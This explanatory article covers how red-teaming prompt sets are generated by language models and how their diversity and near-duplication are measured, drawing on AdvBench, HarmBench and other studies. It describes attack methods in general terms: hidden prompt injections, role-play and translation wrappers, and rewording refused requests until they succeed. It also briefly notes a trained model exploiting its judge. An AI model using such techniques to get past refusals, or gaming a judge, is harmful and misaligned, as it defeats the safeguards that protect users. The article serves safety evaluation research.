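# Diversity and coverage of red-teaming prompts written by language models

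## What is a model-generated red-teaming prompt set?

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) traces the name to US military war games, in which members of the country's own forces played the enemy and red stood for the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists, and later AI developers, adopted the term. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines it as a structured search, by people or AI, for the risks of a new system.

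A red-teaming prompt is an input, usually text, meant to make a language model behave in a harmful or forbidden way. A model-generated set is a collection of such prompts written entirely or mostly by a language model. Sets range from a couple of hundred questions to hundreds of thousands. Developers use them to measure how often a model misbehaves and to train it to misbehave less.

### Attacker, target and judge

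Suppose a restaurant puts a chat assistant on its website and forbids it to give out the recipe for the house soup. To test the ban, the developers use a second language model, called the attacker model, to write messages meant to get the recipe. The assistant, called the target model, answers each message. A judge then checks each answer against a stated rule, here whether it contains the recipe. Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind introduced this method in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), using a trained classifier as the judge.

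A judge can also be a person, a general-purpose language model with a scoring guide, or a short program. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, combined two of these in a public competition on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content a model reads, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the target had carried out the forbidden action, and a language model scored whether the final reply hid the manipulation from the user. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes an attack system that uses three judge models from different companies and counts an attack as successful only when at least two judges agree that it succeeded.

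Human raters also disagree about how successful an attack was. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked three reviewers to rate 1,000 attack transcripts that other people had produced. Agreement among the reviewers and each attack's writer was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to success or failure.

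The usual summary number is the attack success rate, the share of prompts, or of test scenarios, in which the target misbehaves by the judge's rule. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function J that takes a reply R and a prompt P and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Over n prompts the rate is

attack success rate = [J(R₁; P₁) + J(R₂; P₂) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)] / n

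If the attacker model writes twenty messages and six of the replies contain the soup recipe, the rate is 30%.

The success rate of red-teaming depends heavily on what is counted as a unit. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts on Crucible, a public platform where users try to break into systems built on language models. Only 1.97% of single attempts succeeded, but 48.79% of user-challenge pairs ended in a solution because people kept trying. A target may also, by chance, refuse a message once and comply with it a minute later. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, therefore send each attack many times and estimate its probability of success.

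### How a model comes to write the prompts

The simplest method is plain prompting, in which a developer describes the prompts they want and samples many answers from a model. The results depend on the instruction and the model's own tendencies. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), a review of 144 open safety datasets, cites a case in which researchers had GPT-3.5 write 200 harmful questions.

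Other generators start from seed prompts, which are existing prompts that a model rewrites or multiplies. One team in the same review used a Llama model to expand a small set of cyberattack requests written by experts into 1,000 prompts. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) took up to 150 seeds from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and had GPT-4o alter them by risk category and attack style. They then added a persona, a short description of an imagined writer such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor, which the model was meant to use to set the tone, motive and pretext. In the soup example, a seed asking for the recipe might be rewritten once as a political strategist's request and once as a yoga instructor's.

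A developer who wants control over the contents can start with a taxonomy, a fixed list of harm types or attack techniques, and have the model write prompts to fit it. In *AART* (2023), the developer decides which policies, regions and uses of the application matter, builds lists of concepts along each dimension, and has a model combine entries from the lists into prompts. For the restaurant, one combination might be trade secrets, Brazil and customer service. Every prompt keeps the labels it came from, so the developer can see which combinations are missing without anyone having to read and sort the set. The starting configuration of *AutoRISE* similarly crosses nine attack techniques with eight harm categories.

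In reinforcement learning, the attacker model writes a prompt, the judge scores the target's reply, and training makes the attacker more likely to write high-scoring prompts. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the judge is a model that follows a rubric, which another model writes for each attack goal. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the same idea on a much larger scale, with an attacker and a population of defending models training at the same time. The attacker earns reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earn it for resisting the attack and finishing their original task.

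Feedback can also steer an attacker model without any training. In PAIR, as *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) summarises it, an attacker model uses trial and error to find a version of a plain harmful request that the target will answer. If the restaurant's assistant refuses because the recipe is confidential, the attacker can try a different pretext in its next message. Prompts from such a loop are related to one another, and their form depends on which target answered them.

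These methods can be combined. GPT-Red was trained with reinforcement learning, and it also sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. The general-purpose attacker in the other 2026 study starts from model-written seeds. A reader therefore learns little from a label like "synthetic" about where the variety in a set could have come from.

### Where human prompts come from

Paid crowdworkers supplied one of the best-known human collections. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 people in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and paid most of them between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. The instructions told workers to make the assistant say something bad on any topic they chose. They produced 38,961 attacks, about 80% of which came from roughly 50 workers. Payment by the task rewarded the use of templates, and some workers used them, asking for an insult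 for one group after another and changing only the group and the first letter.

Experts have knowledge that a crowdworker may lack. OpenAI picks outside testers for their expertise in areas such as natural science, cybersecurity, regional politics or a particular language. According to *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), OpenAI uses their findings in risk assessment and automated evaluations, so an expert's attack may become an item in a later test set.

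Public competitions draw more people, with a wider range of skill. The prompt-injection contest of Dziemian and colleagues offered $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that much of the traffic in open events may come from beginners or from people who resubmit the same thing, which would make the average contestant a poor measure of human ability. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) documents another contest, which received 461,640 submissions but only 208,095 distinct prompts, partly because contestants tried the same prompt at several levels.

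People who try to break a model write different prompts from people who run into its faults during ordinary use. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, compared crowdworker and competition attacks with conversations that users had flagged because the model behaved badly. About 30% of the flagged conversations fell into a cluster of requests for advice and recommendations, compared with about 0.5% of the crowdworker attacks from Anthropic. The label "human-written" therefore needs a qualifier as much as "synthetic" does.

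Many sets mix human and synthetic material, so "human" and "synthetic" are best read as two ends of a range. Of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, about half were hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them, and 18% came from human-written templates that a program filled in. Among the 102 datasets released since 2023, 21 consisted entirely of model-written items. More than half of the 2024 datasets took some or all of their material from older ones. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) collected jailbreak tactics from real users' attempts, partly by hand and partly with GPT-4, and then combined them with harmful requests to make new attacks. Weidinger and colleagues instead had a program generate the instructions while people wrote the attacks.

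### Variety and coverage

In the restaurant example, the attacker model might write twenty requests for the soup recipe. One is curt, one is full of spelling mistakes, and another is a long, polite letter. The requests vary a lot in style, but they all have the same topic, the soup, and the same harm type (the kind of harm they aim at), which is the disclosure of a trade secret.

The messages may or may not differ in attack technique, the way a prompt is constructed to get past a refusal. Twenty polite rewordings of a direct question use at most one technique. If some messages ask the assistant to play a character who knows the recipe and others hide the question in a translation exercise, the technique varies while the topic and harm type stay the same. Chouldechova and colleagues separate these in their notation, where a base prompt carries the harmful request and a transformation turns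 it into the attack. Topic and harm type are also separate. A request for the soup's recipe and a request for a false claim that the soup cures colds share a topic but involve different harms.

Diversity is how much the prompts within one set differ from each other in a given respect. The twenty soup requests differ a lot in style but not at all in harm type. Coverage is the share of some outside list or reference set that the prompts reach. If the restaurant's policy names ten forbidden behaviours, the twenty requests cover one of them, or 10%. Ten blunt messages in nearly identical wording, one for each forbidden behaviour, would cover the whole policy with hardly any diversity of style.

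A measure of coverage is therefore only as good as the list it is measured against. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated prompt injection, uses a fixed catalogue of techniques rather than the strategies its own attacker develops, because an attacker model that defines its own categories could fill all of them and still miss most of what is possible. Fixed lists also have gaps. When the reviewers for Ganguli and colleagues sorted attacks under 20 topic tags, they often chose "Other".

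The same dataset shows that size and variety do not guarantee coverage, even with human writers. Its attacks range from hate speech to animal abuse and subtle misinformation, but the researchers saw none that targeted the models' ability to write code, although the training data had included Python. The released set also lacks attacks that ask a model to play a malevolent character, which the researchers knew from informal tests to work.

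### Why developers turned to generated prompts

An early reason for using models to write red-teaming prompts was cost. Ganguli and colleagues called their own fully manual approach "expensive (and possibly slow)" at scale. In 2026, OpenAI gave the related reason that human exercises take a long time to design and run, and yield good examples of attacks but too few to train a model on. The clearest advantage of machines is the number of attempts they can make. They do not always reach a first success sooner. Mulla and colleagues found that on some challenges that call for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand often did so about five times faster than automated attackers.

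Developers also worry about how the work affects testers, who may spend the day playing a racist or an abuser and have to think like one. Pendse and colleagues cite reports of guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts among testers. The evidence is thin, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) acknowledges, and mixed. Workers in the Anthropic study, who could choose topics within their own tolerance, mostly said they enjoyed the task. Human testing has continued alongside automated testing, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still lists adversarial testing among the jobs of the company's crowd workers.

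Variety became a concern because a model can write twenty thousand soup requests as easily as twenty. If one phrasing always gets the recipe, an attacker model that repeats it scores 100%. Generators do tend to narrow onto a few patterns, which is known as mode collapse. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or else produce novel attacks that fail. By July 2026 the company listed diversity among the things that human exercises could not supply enough of. Both statements can be true, since a generator may produce more distinct attacks in total than any human team while repeating itself far more often per prompt.

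## How is the diversity of a prompt set measured?

To compare how much attacker models repeat themselves, researchers measure the diversity of each model's prompt set in four main ways. They count repeated words, average the distance between the prompts' meanings, estimate how many distinct prompts a set amounts to, or sort the prompts into categories and check how evenly they are spread. All four methods use only the prompts in the set. Comparing the set with an outside list of failures measures coverage, which requires other tools.

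### Word overlap

An n-gram is a run of n words in a row. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set as a share of all its n-grams:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

The messages "give me the soup recipe" and "give me the soup secret", sent to the restaurant's assistant, each contain four bigrams, or two-word sequences, and share three of them. A set of these two messages therefore has five different bigrams out of eight, a distinct-2 of 0.625. Ten copies of the recipe message would have four different bigrams out of forty, a distinct-2 of 0.1.

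In *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*, Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) calculated this ratio both within single prompts and across whole sets. Only the whole-set ratio reflects repetition between prompts. A thousand copies of one sentence would get a perfect within-prompt score if the sentence repeated no words.

Self-BLEU builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that rates a text by how many of its n-grams also occur in one or more reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the rest of the set as the references. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, write it for a set V as

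Self-BLEU(V) = average, over every text t in V, of BLEU(t, all the other texts in V)

A low Self-BLEU value means little overlap between texts and so more diversity, but papers calculate Self-BLEU in several ways. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares texts two at a time and averages the results, while *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes a version that compares each new prompt with the earlier ones. Readers therefore cannot safely compare Self-BLEU values from different papers.

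When all the other texts serve as references together, a bigger set offers more chances of a match, so its Self-BLEU tends to rise. The usual remedy is to compare samples of a fixed size k:

Self-BLEU⁽ᵏ⁾(V) = average of Self-BLEU(W) over all subsets W of V that contain k texts

Researchers estimate this from random subsets rather than calculating it for every subset. Lee and colleagues (2023) averaged it over 100 random subsets, which gives a steadier estimate than the single random subset used in earlier red-teaming work.

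*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) offers a quick substitute for n-gram counts: dividing a text's original size by its compressed size. Compression programs such as gzip store repeated strings only once, so this ratio rises with repetition. On news summaries, it correlated strongly with most n-gram scores but only weakly with Self-BLEU, and the paper recommends reporting both the ratio and Self-BLEU. Compressing the sequence of parts of speech instead of the words reveals repeated sentence patterns, and this version detected more differences between human and model summaries than any other score in the comparison.

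None of these scores measures meaning. A request for the recipe for the house soup and a question about how the kitchen makes its signature broth have hardly any words in common, even though they mean the same thing.

### Average distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. For two embeddings a and b, the standard distance is

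cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) calls cosine distance the most widely used measure of diversity in red teaming. The distance between two prompts is 0 when their embeddings point the same way, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are opposite. A set's score is the mean distance over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of its n prompts.

Mean pairwise distance can hide clusters. Suppose an attacker model writes 100 prompts, of which 50 are copies of a request for the soup recipe and 50 are copies of an unrelated request to insult another diner. Of the 4,950 pairs, 2,500 contain one request of each kind, at a distance of 1, and the rest contain two identical texts, at a distance of 0. The mean is 2,500/4,950, or about 0.505. If another attacker writes 100 different prompts, each at a distance of 0.5 from every other, the mean is 0.5. The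 two sets score as almost equally diverse, although the first contains only two distinct prompts.

### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, instead borrowed an approach from ecology, where researchers describe a population by its effective number of species. A forest split evenly among ten species has an effective number of ten. If one species makes up nearly the whole forest, the number is close to one, even if there are many rare species.

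To apply this to texts, one first fills an n × n table K with the similarity of every pair, where each text has a similarity of 1 with itself. Dividing the table by n and finding its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ gives n numbers that are never negative and add up to 1. Roughly speaking, each one is the share of the set that lies along a separate direction of difference. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

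Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

It equals 1 when all the texts are identical and n when no two have anything in common.

In the recipe-and-insult set, two eigenvalues are 0.5 and the rest are 0. The entropy is log 2, so the Vendi Score is 2, the number of different messages. In the set where every pair is 0.5 apart, one eigenvalue is 0.505 and the other 99 are 0.005 each, which gives a score of about 19. The score is well below 100 because every prompt is half similar to every other.

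The same thing happens in real data. Friedman and Dieng compared molecules designed by several generative models, using 2,500 from each. One model ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but was the least diverse by the Vendi Score. It had produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, and the clusters were far enough apart to keep the average dissimilarity high. They also tested image captions in groups of five. Human captions scored 4.88 out of 5, while captions generated by a standard method scored about 3.

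The Vendi Score works with any suitable similarity measure. The caption test used word overlap, and other studies use embeddings, so readers need to know which measure a study used to tell what kind of variety it measured.

### Spread over categories

If every prompt has a label, such as its harm type, a developer can count labels instead of comparing texts. Let p be the share of prompts in each category. The entropy is

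H = −Σ p log p

and exp(H) is the effective number of categories. Suppose the restaurant's policy lists ten forbidden behaviours, and an attacker writes 91 requests for the soup recipe and one prompt for each of the other nine. The set touches every item on the list, so its coverage is 100%, but its effective number of harm types is only about 1.6. Ten prompts for each behaviour would give exactly 10.

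Entropy does not measure how similar the items within a category are. Friedman and Dieng examined two image generators that could both produce all 1,000 classes in a test dataset. Entropy gave effective numbers of classes of 921 and 949, but the Vendi Scores were 747 and 867. Uneven use of the classes could not fully explain why the Vendi Scores were below 1,000.

Labels matter because a set of prompts can look diverse by embedding distance and still target one kind of harm. Yun and colleagues saw this in small attacker models they trained with reinforcement learning. One received a bonus for prompts whose embeddings differed from earlier ones. Another was trained with a GFlowNet, a method meant to sample many kinds of successful prompt instead of converging on the best one. Both produced prompts with fairly high cosine distances, but the prompts fell into a few hazard categories. In the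 published examples, the attacker with the novelty bonus repeatedly wrote prompts about weaknesses in computer networks, and the GFlowNet attacker repeatedly wrote prompts about how to find out where someone lives. The paper gives only about half a dozen examples per method, but its plots for four target models show the same pattern.

They proposed a measure called categorical distance to expose the problem. A classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, assigns each prompt to one of 11 hazard categories or marks it as non-toxic. Each prompt then becomes a list of twelve numbers, with a 1 for its category and 0 everywhere else, and the score is the mean cosine distance between these lists. Two lists are at distance 0 if the categories match and 1 if they differ, so the score is simply the share of pairs in different categories. If n is the number of prompts and m the number in each category,

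categorical distance = 1 − Σ m(m − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

A set that is entirely in one category scores 0, and a large set spread evenly over all twelve scores about 0.92. The restaurant set with 91 recipe requests scores 0.17.

This measure also has weaknesses. It counts non-toxic as a category, so a set that is half harmless and half about privacy scores the same as one that is half about privacy and half hate speech. Yun and colleagues deal with this by plotting the score against the share of prompts that draw a toxic reply. The categories are also broad. Llama Guard 2 puts fraud, arson, drug offences and hacking under non-violent crimes, so a set made up only of these would score 0.

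Labels can also be unreliable. Bavalatti and colleagues had GPT-4o mini sort 119,561 image prompts by a single taxonomy and found that its labels often differed from those given by the datasets' creators. The model put most of the prompts originally labelled as discrimination or bias under sexual content. Entropy could therefore differ greatly depending on which set of labels is used.

*SynAE* (2026), a framework for checking synthetic test data, reports the Vendi Score because the score requires no knowledge of the subject. It also reports a measure based on chosen attributes because that is easier to interpret, but the user has to know which attributes matter.

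### How well the measures work

Most diversity measures do well on easy tests. In *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025), two Llama 2 models wrote datasets at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next word, and higher values generally give more varied text. Across all eight test conditions, the rank correlation with temperature was at least 0.97 for distinct-n and at least 0.98 for the Vendi Score. A measure based on clustering was erratic, with correlations from −0.11 to 0.97. When three people compared the datasets for diversity, their rankings also followed temperature closely.

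Detecting a change in temperature is an easy test for a diversity measure, because a higher temperature also changes the wording, which a simple count of words can pick up. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether the measures can separate different ways of solving a maths problem from different ways of writing up the same solution. This resembles the difference between an attack technique and its phrasing. Human annotators judged 80 pairs of correct solutions. Bigram distance and cosine distance were sometimes larger between two versions of the same approach than between two different approaches.

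The researchers traced the errors to two causes. First, correct solutions to a problem share a lot of text whatever their approach, such as the restated conditions, and this obscures the part that differs. Second, paraphrase makes similar solutions look different, and light rewording was enough to push solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different ones. In a further test on sets of four solutions, the existing measures could usually tell a set with one approach from a set with two, but they did much worse at telling two from three, or three from four.

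The size of these errors may not carry over from maths solutions to red-teaming prompts, but both causes have obvious counterparts there. Many attacks wrap different requests in the same long role-play script, and twenty polite rewordings of the soup request are paraphrases of one another.

The measures get even worse when developers train a model to score well on them. In the maths study, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters used an average of 1.96 approaches in 16 correct solutions before reinforcement learning, and 1.76 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding a reward for either embedding distance or low word overlap reduced the average to about 1.5. On a smaller model, however, the embedding reward did slightly better than ordinary training. Rewarding solutions that a language-model judge rated as diverse did not solve the problem, because the model being trained learned to exploit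 the judge's preferences.

### When word counts and embeddings disagree

The eight image-prompt sets in the review by Bavalatti and colleagues show how far apart the rankings can be.

| Prompt set | Prompts | Distinct-2 | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA Diffusion | 812 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| SneakyPrompt | 200 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| P4D | 4,467 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| I2P | 4,522 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Adversarial Nibbler | 924 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
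| ART | 6,571 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| LatentGuardCoPro | 46,072 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| SafeGenExplicit56k | 55,993 | 0.24 | 0.59 |

MMA Diffusion ranks first by distinct bigrams (distinct-2) but second to last by embedding distance. Its creators replaced sensitive words in explicit prompts to get past filters, which produces unusual strings on a narrow subject. LatentGuardCoPro, whose prompts were written by a language model from a list of unsafe concepts, has the highest embedding distance but the second-lowest distinct-2.

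Size explains part of this. Distinct-2 tends to fall as a set grows, even if the writing is no more repetitive, and the two largest sets have the lowest scores. The embedding ranking looks more trustworthy here, and the harm labels support it. The three sets with the highest cosine distance are the three that the reviewers found best balanced across harm categories, and the three with the lowest are the worst balanced.

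That seems to contradict *Active Attacks*, where high cosine distance went with a narrow range of harms. But the sets in the review came from very different projects, and their subjects differ enough that the difference shows in embeddings. *Active Attacks* compared trained attackers, one of which was rewarded directly for cosine distance. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* also warns that pursuing diversity in embeddings does not necessarily produce diverse attack styles or risk categories.

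In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) found a similar disagreement between diversity measures, but for unsafe answers instead of prompts. They compared independent samples from a model with answers that their own method had selected for quality and variety. For a Llama 2 model on one benchmark, the independent samples looked more varied by distinct-1 (0.29 against 0.25), while the selected answers were further apart by cosine distance (0.26 against 0.20). The researchers attribute this to the independent samples varying more on the surface and the selected answers varying more in meaning. Set size may also contribute, since they scored only the unsafe answers and their method usually found more of them.

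### What distorts a comparison

Set size affects the measures differently. Distinct-n falls as a set grows, because added text increasingly repeats n-grams already in the set. The Vendi Score can rise even when the mean distance between prompts stays the same. If every pair of prompts is 0.5 apart, 100 prompts score about 19 and 1,000 prompts score about 63. Comparing random samples of equal size removes the effect of set size. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, which compares model and human writing, draws 20 random samples of model text, each the size of the human set, and averages the results for both Self-BLEU and embedding similarity.

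Prompt length has a similar effect on word counts. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) explains that the longer a text runs, the less likely the next word is to be new. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, full newspaper articles of about 452 words each scored 2.64 on a combined n-gram measure with a maximum of 4, while their first three sentences scored 3.04. Self-BLEU depended much less on length. Cutting every text to the length of the shortest makes the scores comparable, but in red-teaming prompts it may remove a harmful request that comes at the end of a long pretext. A study should at least give the average length beside the score.

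Embedding scores depend on the model that produced the embeddings. Bavalatti and colleagues used MiniLM, a small open model, and the study of teaching texts used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, so a distance of 0.8 in one study would not mean the same as 0.8 in the other. Friedman and Dieng warn that a similarity function that is too sensitive makes every set look diverse, and one that is too coarse makes every set look uniform. BERTScore, which compares texts through a language model's internal representations, was too coarse for news summaries. Its scores barely differed between human and model writing, even after the researchers matched the lengths. Changing the embedding model does not always solve the problem. Lee and colleagues (2026) tried several on their maths solutions and saw the same failures.

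Nonsense can score very well on diversity measures because random text repeats few n-grams and samples of it have little in common. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using the Vendi Score alongside a measure of quality, and the same applies to distinct-n and average distance. In red teaming, the natural measure of quality is whether the attack works.

A diversity score also depends on which prompts are counted. Suppose an attacker sends the restaurant's assistant 90 unrelated questions that it handles properly and ten copies of one message that gets the recipe. The full set looks highly diverse, but the attacker has found only one failure. Lee and colleagues (2023) avoid this by calculating Self-BLEU⁽ᵏ⁾ only on prompts that got an offensive reply. The score then depends on the target and the judge as well as the attacker. Nearly every prompt may succeed against a weak target, while a strong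 one may leave fewer than k successes to measure. A study that counts only successes therefore needs to report how many there were.

### Choosing a measure

The right choice depends on what a developer wants to know.

| Question | Measure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Do the prompts reuse the same phrases? | Self-BLEU, distinct-n or compression ratio | Compare equal numbers of prompts of similar length |
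| How different in meaning are two typical prompts? | Mean pairwise cosine distance | Use one embedding model throughout |
| How many separate prompts does the set amount to? | Vendi Score | Compare equal numbers and name the similarity function |
| How evenly do the prompts spread over harm types? | Effective number of categories, or categorical distance | Use one taxonomy and one labeller, and leave out harmless prompts |
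| How evenly do they spread over attack techniques? | Effective number of categories, with technique labels | Check a sample of the labels by hand |

Diversity measures can disagree, as they do for the twenty soup requests. The requests differ in style, so their distinct-n is high, but they all fall under one harm type, so their effective number of harm types is 1. If ten are direct requests, five use role-play and five hide the question in a translation exercise, the effective number of techniques is about 2.8.

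## How many prompts in these sets are near-duplicates?

A near-duplicate is a prompt so similar to another, by a stated measure and threshold, that it tests almost the same thing. The number of near-duplicates depends heavily on the threshold. In AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, about 89% have a close match in the set at one threshold, and a little over 11% do at a much stricter one.

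### How programs find them

Exact matching is the test that needs the least computation. A program computes a hash for each prompt, a short code that is the same for identical texts, and keeps one prompt per code. Removing formatting differences first catches a few more copies, but the test still misses prompts that differ by a single word. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a test set of harmful add-ons for AI agents, started with 8,414 records. Exact matching reduced them to 7,562, and cleaning up the formatting removed only another 23.

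The next test compares n-grams of words or characters, known here as shingles. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = number of shingles in both A and B / number of shingles in A or B

"Give me the soup recipe" and "Give me the soup secret" contain five different pairs of adjacent words between them. They share three of those pairs, so their similarity is 0.6.

Comparing every pair takes too long in a large set, since 20,000 prompts make about 200 million pairs. MinHash avoids most of these comparisons. It uses a random hash function to turn each of a prompt's shingles into a number and keeps only the smallest. The probability that two prompts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. With 100 hash functions, each prompt gets a signature of 100 numbers, and the two soup messages would match in about 60 places. The program then compares only prompts whose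 signatures match over a whole block of numbers.

In a small set, it is practical to compare every pair of prompts. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities in chemistry and biology, compares runs of eight characters across all 19,900 pairs of its 200 harmful queries. At a similarity threshold of 0.8, 38 of the queries were redundant. Exact matching would have missed all 38, because no two queries were identical.

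Like other measures of word overlap, shingles miss rewordings. "Tell me how the soup is made" and "give me the soup recipe" have a similarity of only 0.11. Embeddings can detect such pairs. A program calculates the cosine similarity (1 minus the cosine distance) of each pair of embeddings, links prompts whose similarity is above a threshold, and merges linked prompts into clusters. *Cookie-Bench* (2026), a set of requests for web pages, links and merges requests in the same way after an exact-matching step, with a default threshold of 0.85. It uses weighted counts of character runs instead of embeddings so that the tool runs on an ordinary computer and leaves a record of every merge. Human reviewers made the final adjustments because the tool cannot identify a request's purpose.

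Merging can put two prompts in the same cluster even if they are not near-duplicates of each other. Suppose prompts A and B have a similarity of 0.9, as do B and C, but A and C have a similarity of only 0.75. At a threshold of 0.85, all three end up in one cluster, although A and C fall below the threshold. In a long chain of such pairs, the first and last prompts may have little in common.

When near-duplicates are grouped into clusters, a paper could report either of two duplication rates. In *FUSE*, ten clusters contain 48 of the 200 queries, so 24% of the queries have a near-duplicate. Keeping one query from each cluster removes 38 queries, or 19% of the set.

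### Why the threshold decides the answer

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports duplication rates for descriptions of software tools that AI models can use, at several cosine similarity thresholds. In BFCL, a benchmark of tool use, 16.7% of the 2,724 descriptions were redundant at a threshold of 0.70. The share fell to 9.7% at 0.80, 6.2% at 0.85 and 2.7% at 0.90.

No single similarity threshold suits every kind of text. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) removed similar items from several benchmarks but used a more lenient threshold for MMLU, a collection of exam questions, because questions from one curriculum naturally resemble each other. Red-teaming prompts also resemble each other, since they all ask for something forbidden and often share stock phrases.

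Even an embedding test can miss a paraphrase of one template. Suppose an attacker model writes one scene in which a retired chef teaches the soup recipe to an apprentice, and another in which a food critic reads it out to an editor. The request and the attack technique are the same, but the embeddings also reflect the different characters and settings. If the similarity is 0.80, the scenes count as near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.75 but as separate prompts at 0.85. Rewording made embedding distances misleading in the same way in the maths solutions that Lee and colleagues studied.

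Lowering the threshold catches more paraphrases, but it also merges prompts that test different things. For example, a 200-word role-play script might end with a request for the recipe, and a second version might change only the last five words to ask for another diner's phone number. If no word pair repeats within the script, the two versions have a Jaccard similarity of 0.95, even though one concerns a trade secret and the other a person's privacy. *MaliciousSkillBench* therefore counts shared templates separately and does not treat them as proof that two attacks are the same.

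Another approach is to compare results instead of texts. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* also removed items that ranked a group of models in nearly the same order as another item, because the second item adds little information about how the models differ. This could catch a paraphrase that shares few words with the original, but it requires running every item on many models first.

### AdvBench and HarmBench

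People who work with public AI safety datasets had already noticed repetition in them. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) said that the more than 100 labelled harmful actions in BeaverTails were mostly the same actions reworded. Another found that many AdvBench prompts differed only superficially.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured repetition in AdvBench and HarmBench by comparing all the items within each set at similarity thresholds from 0.70 to 0.99. An item counted as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other item reached the threshold, and as unique otherwise. Since there is no agreed threshold, they made the same measurement on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using samples the same size as each safety set.

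In AdvBench, over 45% of the items were near-identical to another item at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% were almost exact copies at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the maths problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, but 16% of its items were duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of the maths problems in a sample of the same size.

The comparison with maths problems is more informative than any of the percentages alone because the method is the same. Differences in format probably explain some of the gap, since the maths problems are short stories with their own names and numbers, while a typical AdvBench item is a one-sentence command. Format is unlikely to explain most of it, because HarmBench also has many short, self-contained requests but far fewer duplicates.

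The 11% figure means that about 57 items in AdvBench had no close match. The total number of different requests is higher, because the other 463 or so items form clusters, and each cluster contributes at least one more request. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of unique behaviours in AdvBench at 58, after removing duplicates both by program and by hand. The two numbers are close only by coincidence, because the first leaves the clusters out and the second counts each of them once.

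Near-duplicate prompts can produce different results. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), who created AdvBench, had one team member reword the requests on which their attack had failed against GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each. Nearly all of them then succeeded, in some cases after a change to the opening words. That was an old model under a particular attack, but the result suggests that Golchin and Wetter go too far in arguing that one item from a cluster is enough to test a model on that intent. Deleting all near-duplicates loses some information, although treating each one as separate evidence exaggerates how much there is.

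### What the two sets show about authorship

A language model wrote most of AdvBench. Zou and colleagues wrote 50 harmful requests themselves, picked five at random as examples and asked Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, an open model without safety training, for ten new ones. They repeated this with other random examples. They report a total of 500 requests, but the set that Golchin and Wetter checked has 520. At ten per round, 500 requests take at least 50 rounds, so each handwritten request would have served as an example about five times on average. They describe no step that compares new requests with those from earlier rounds.

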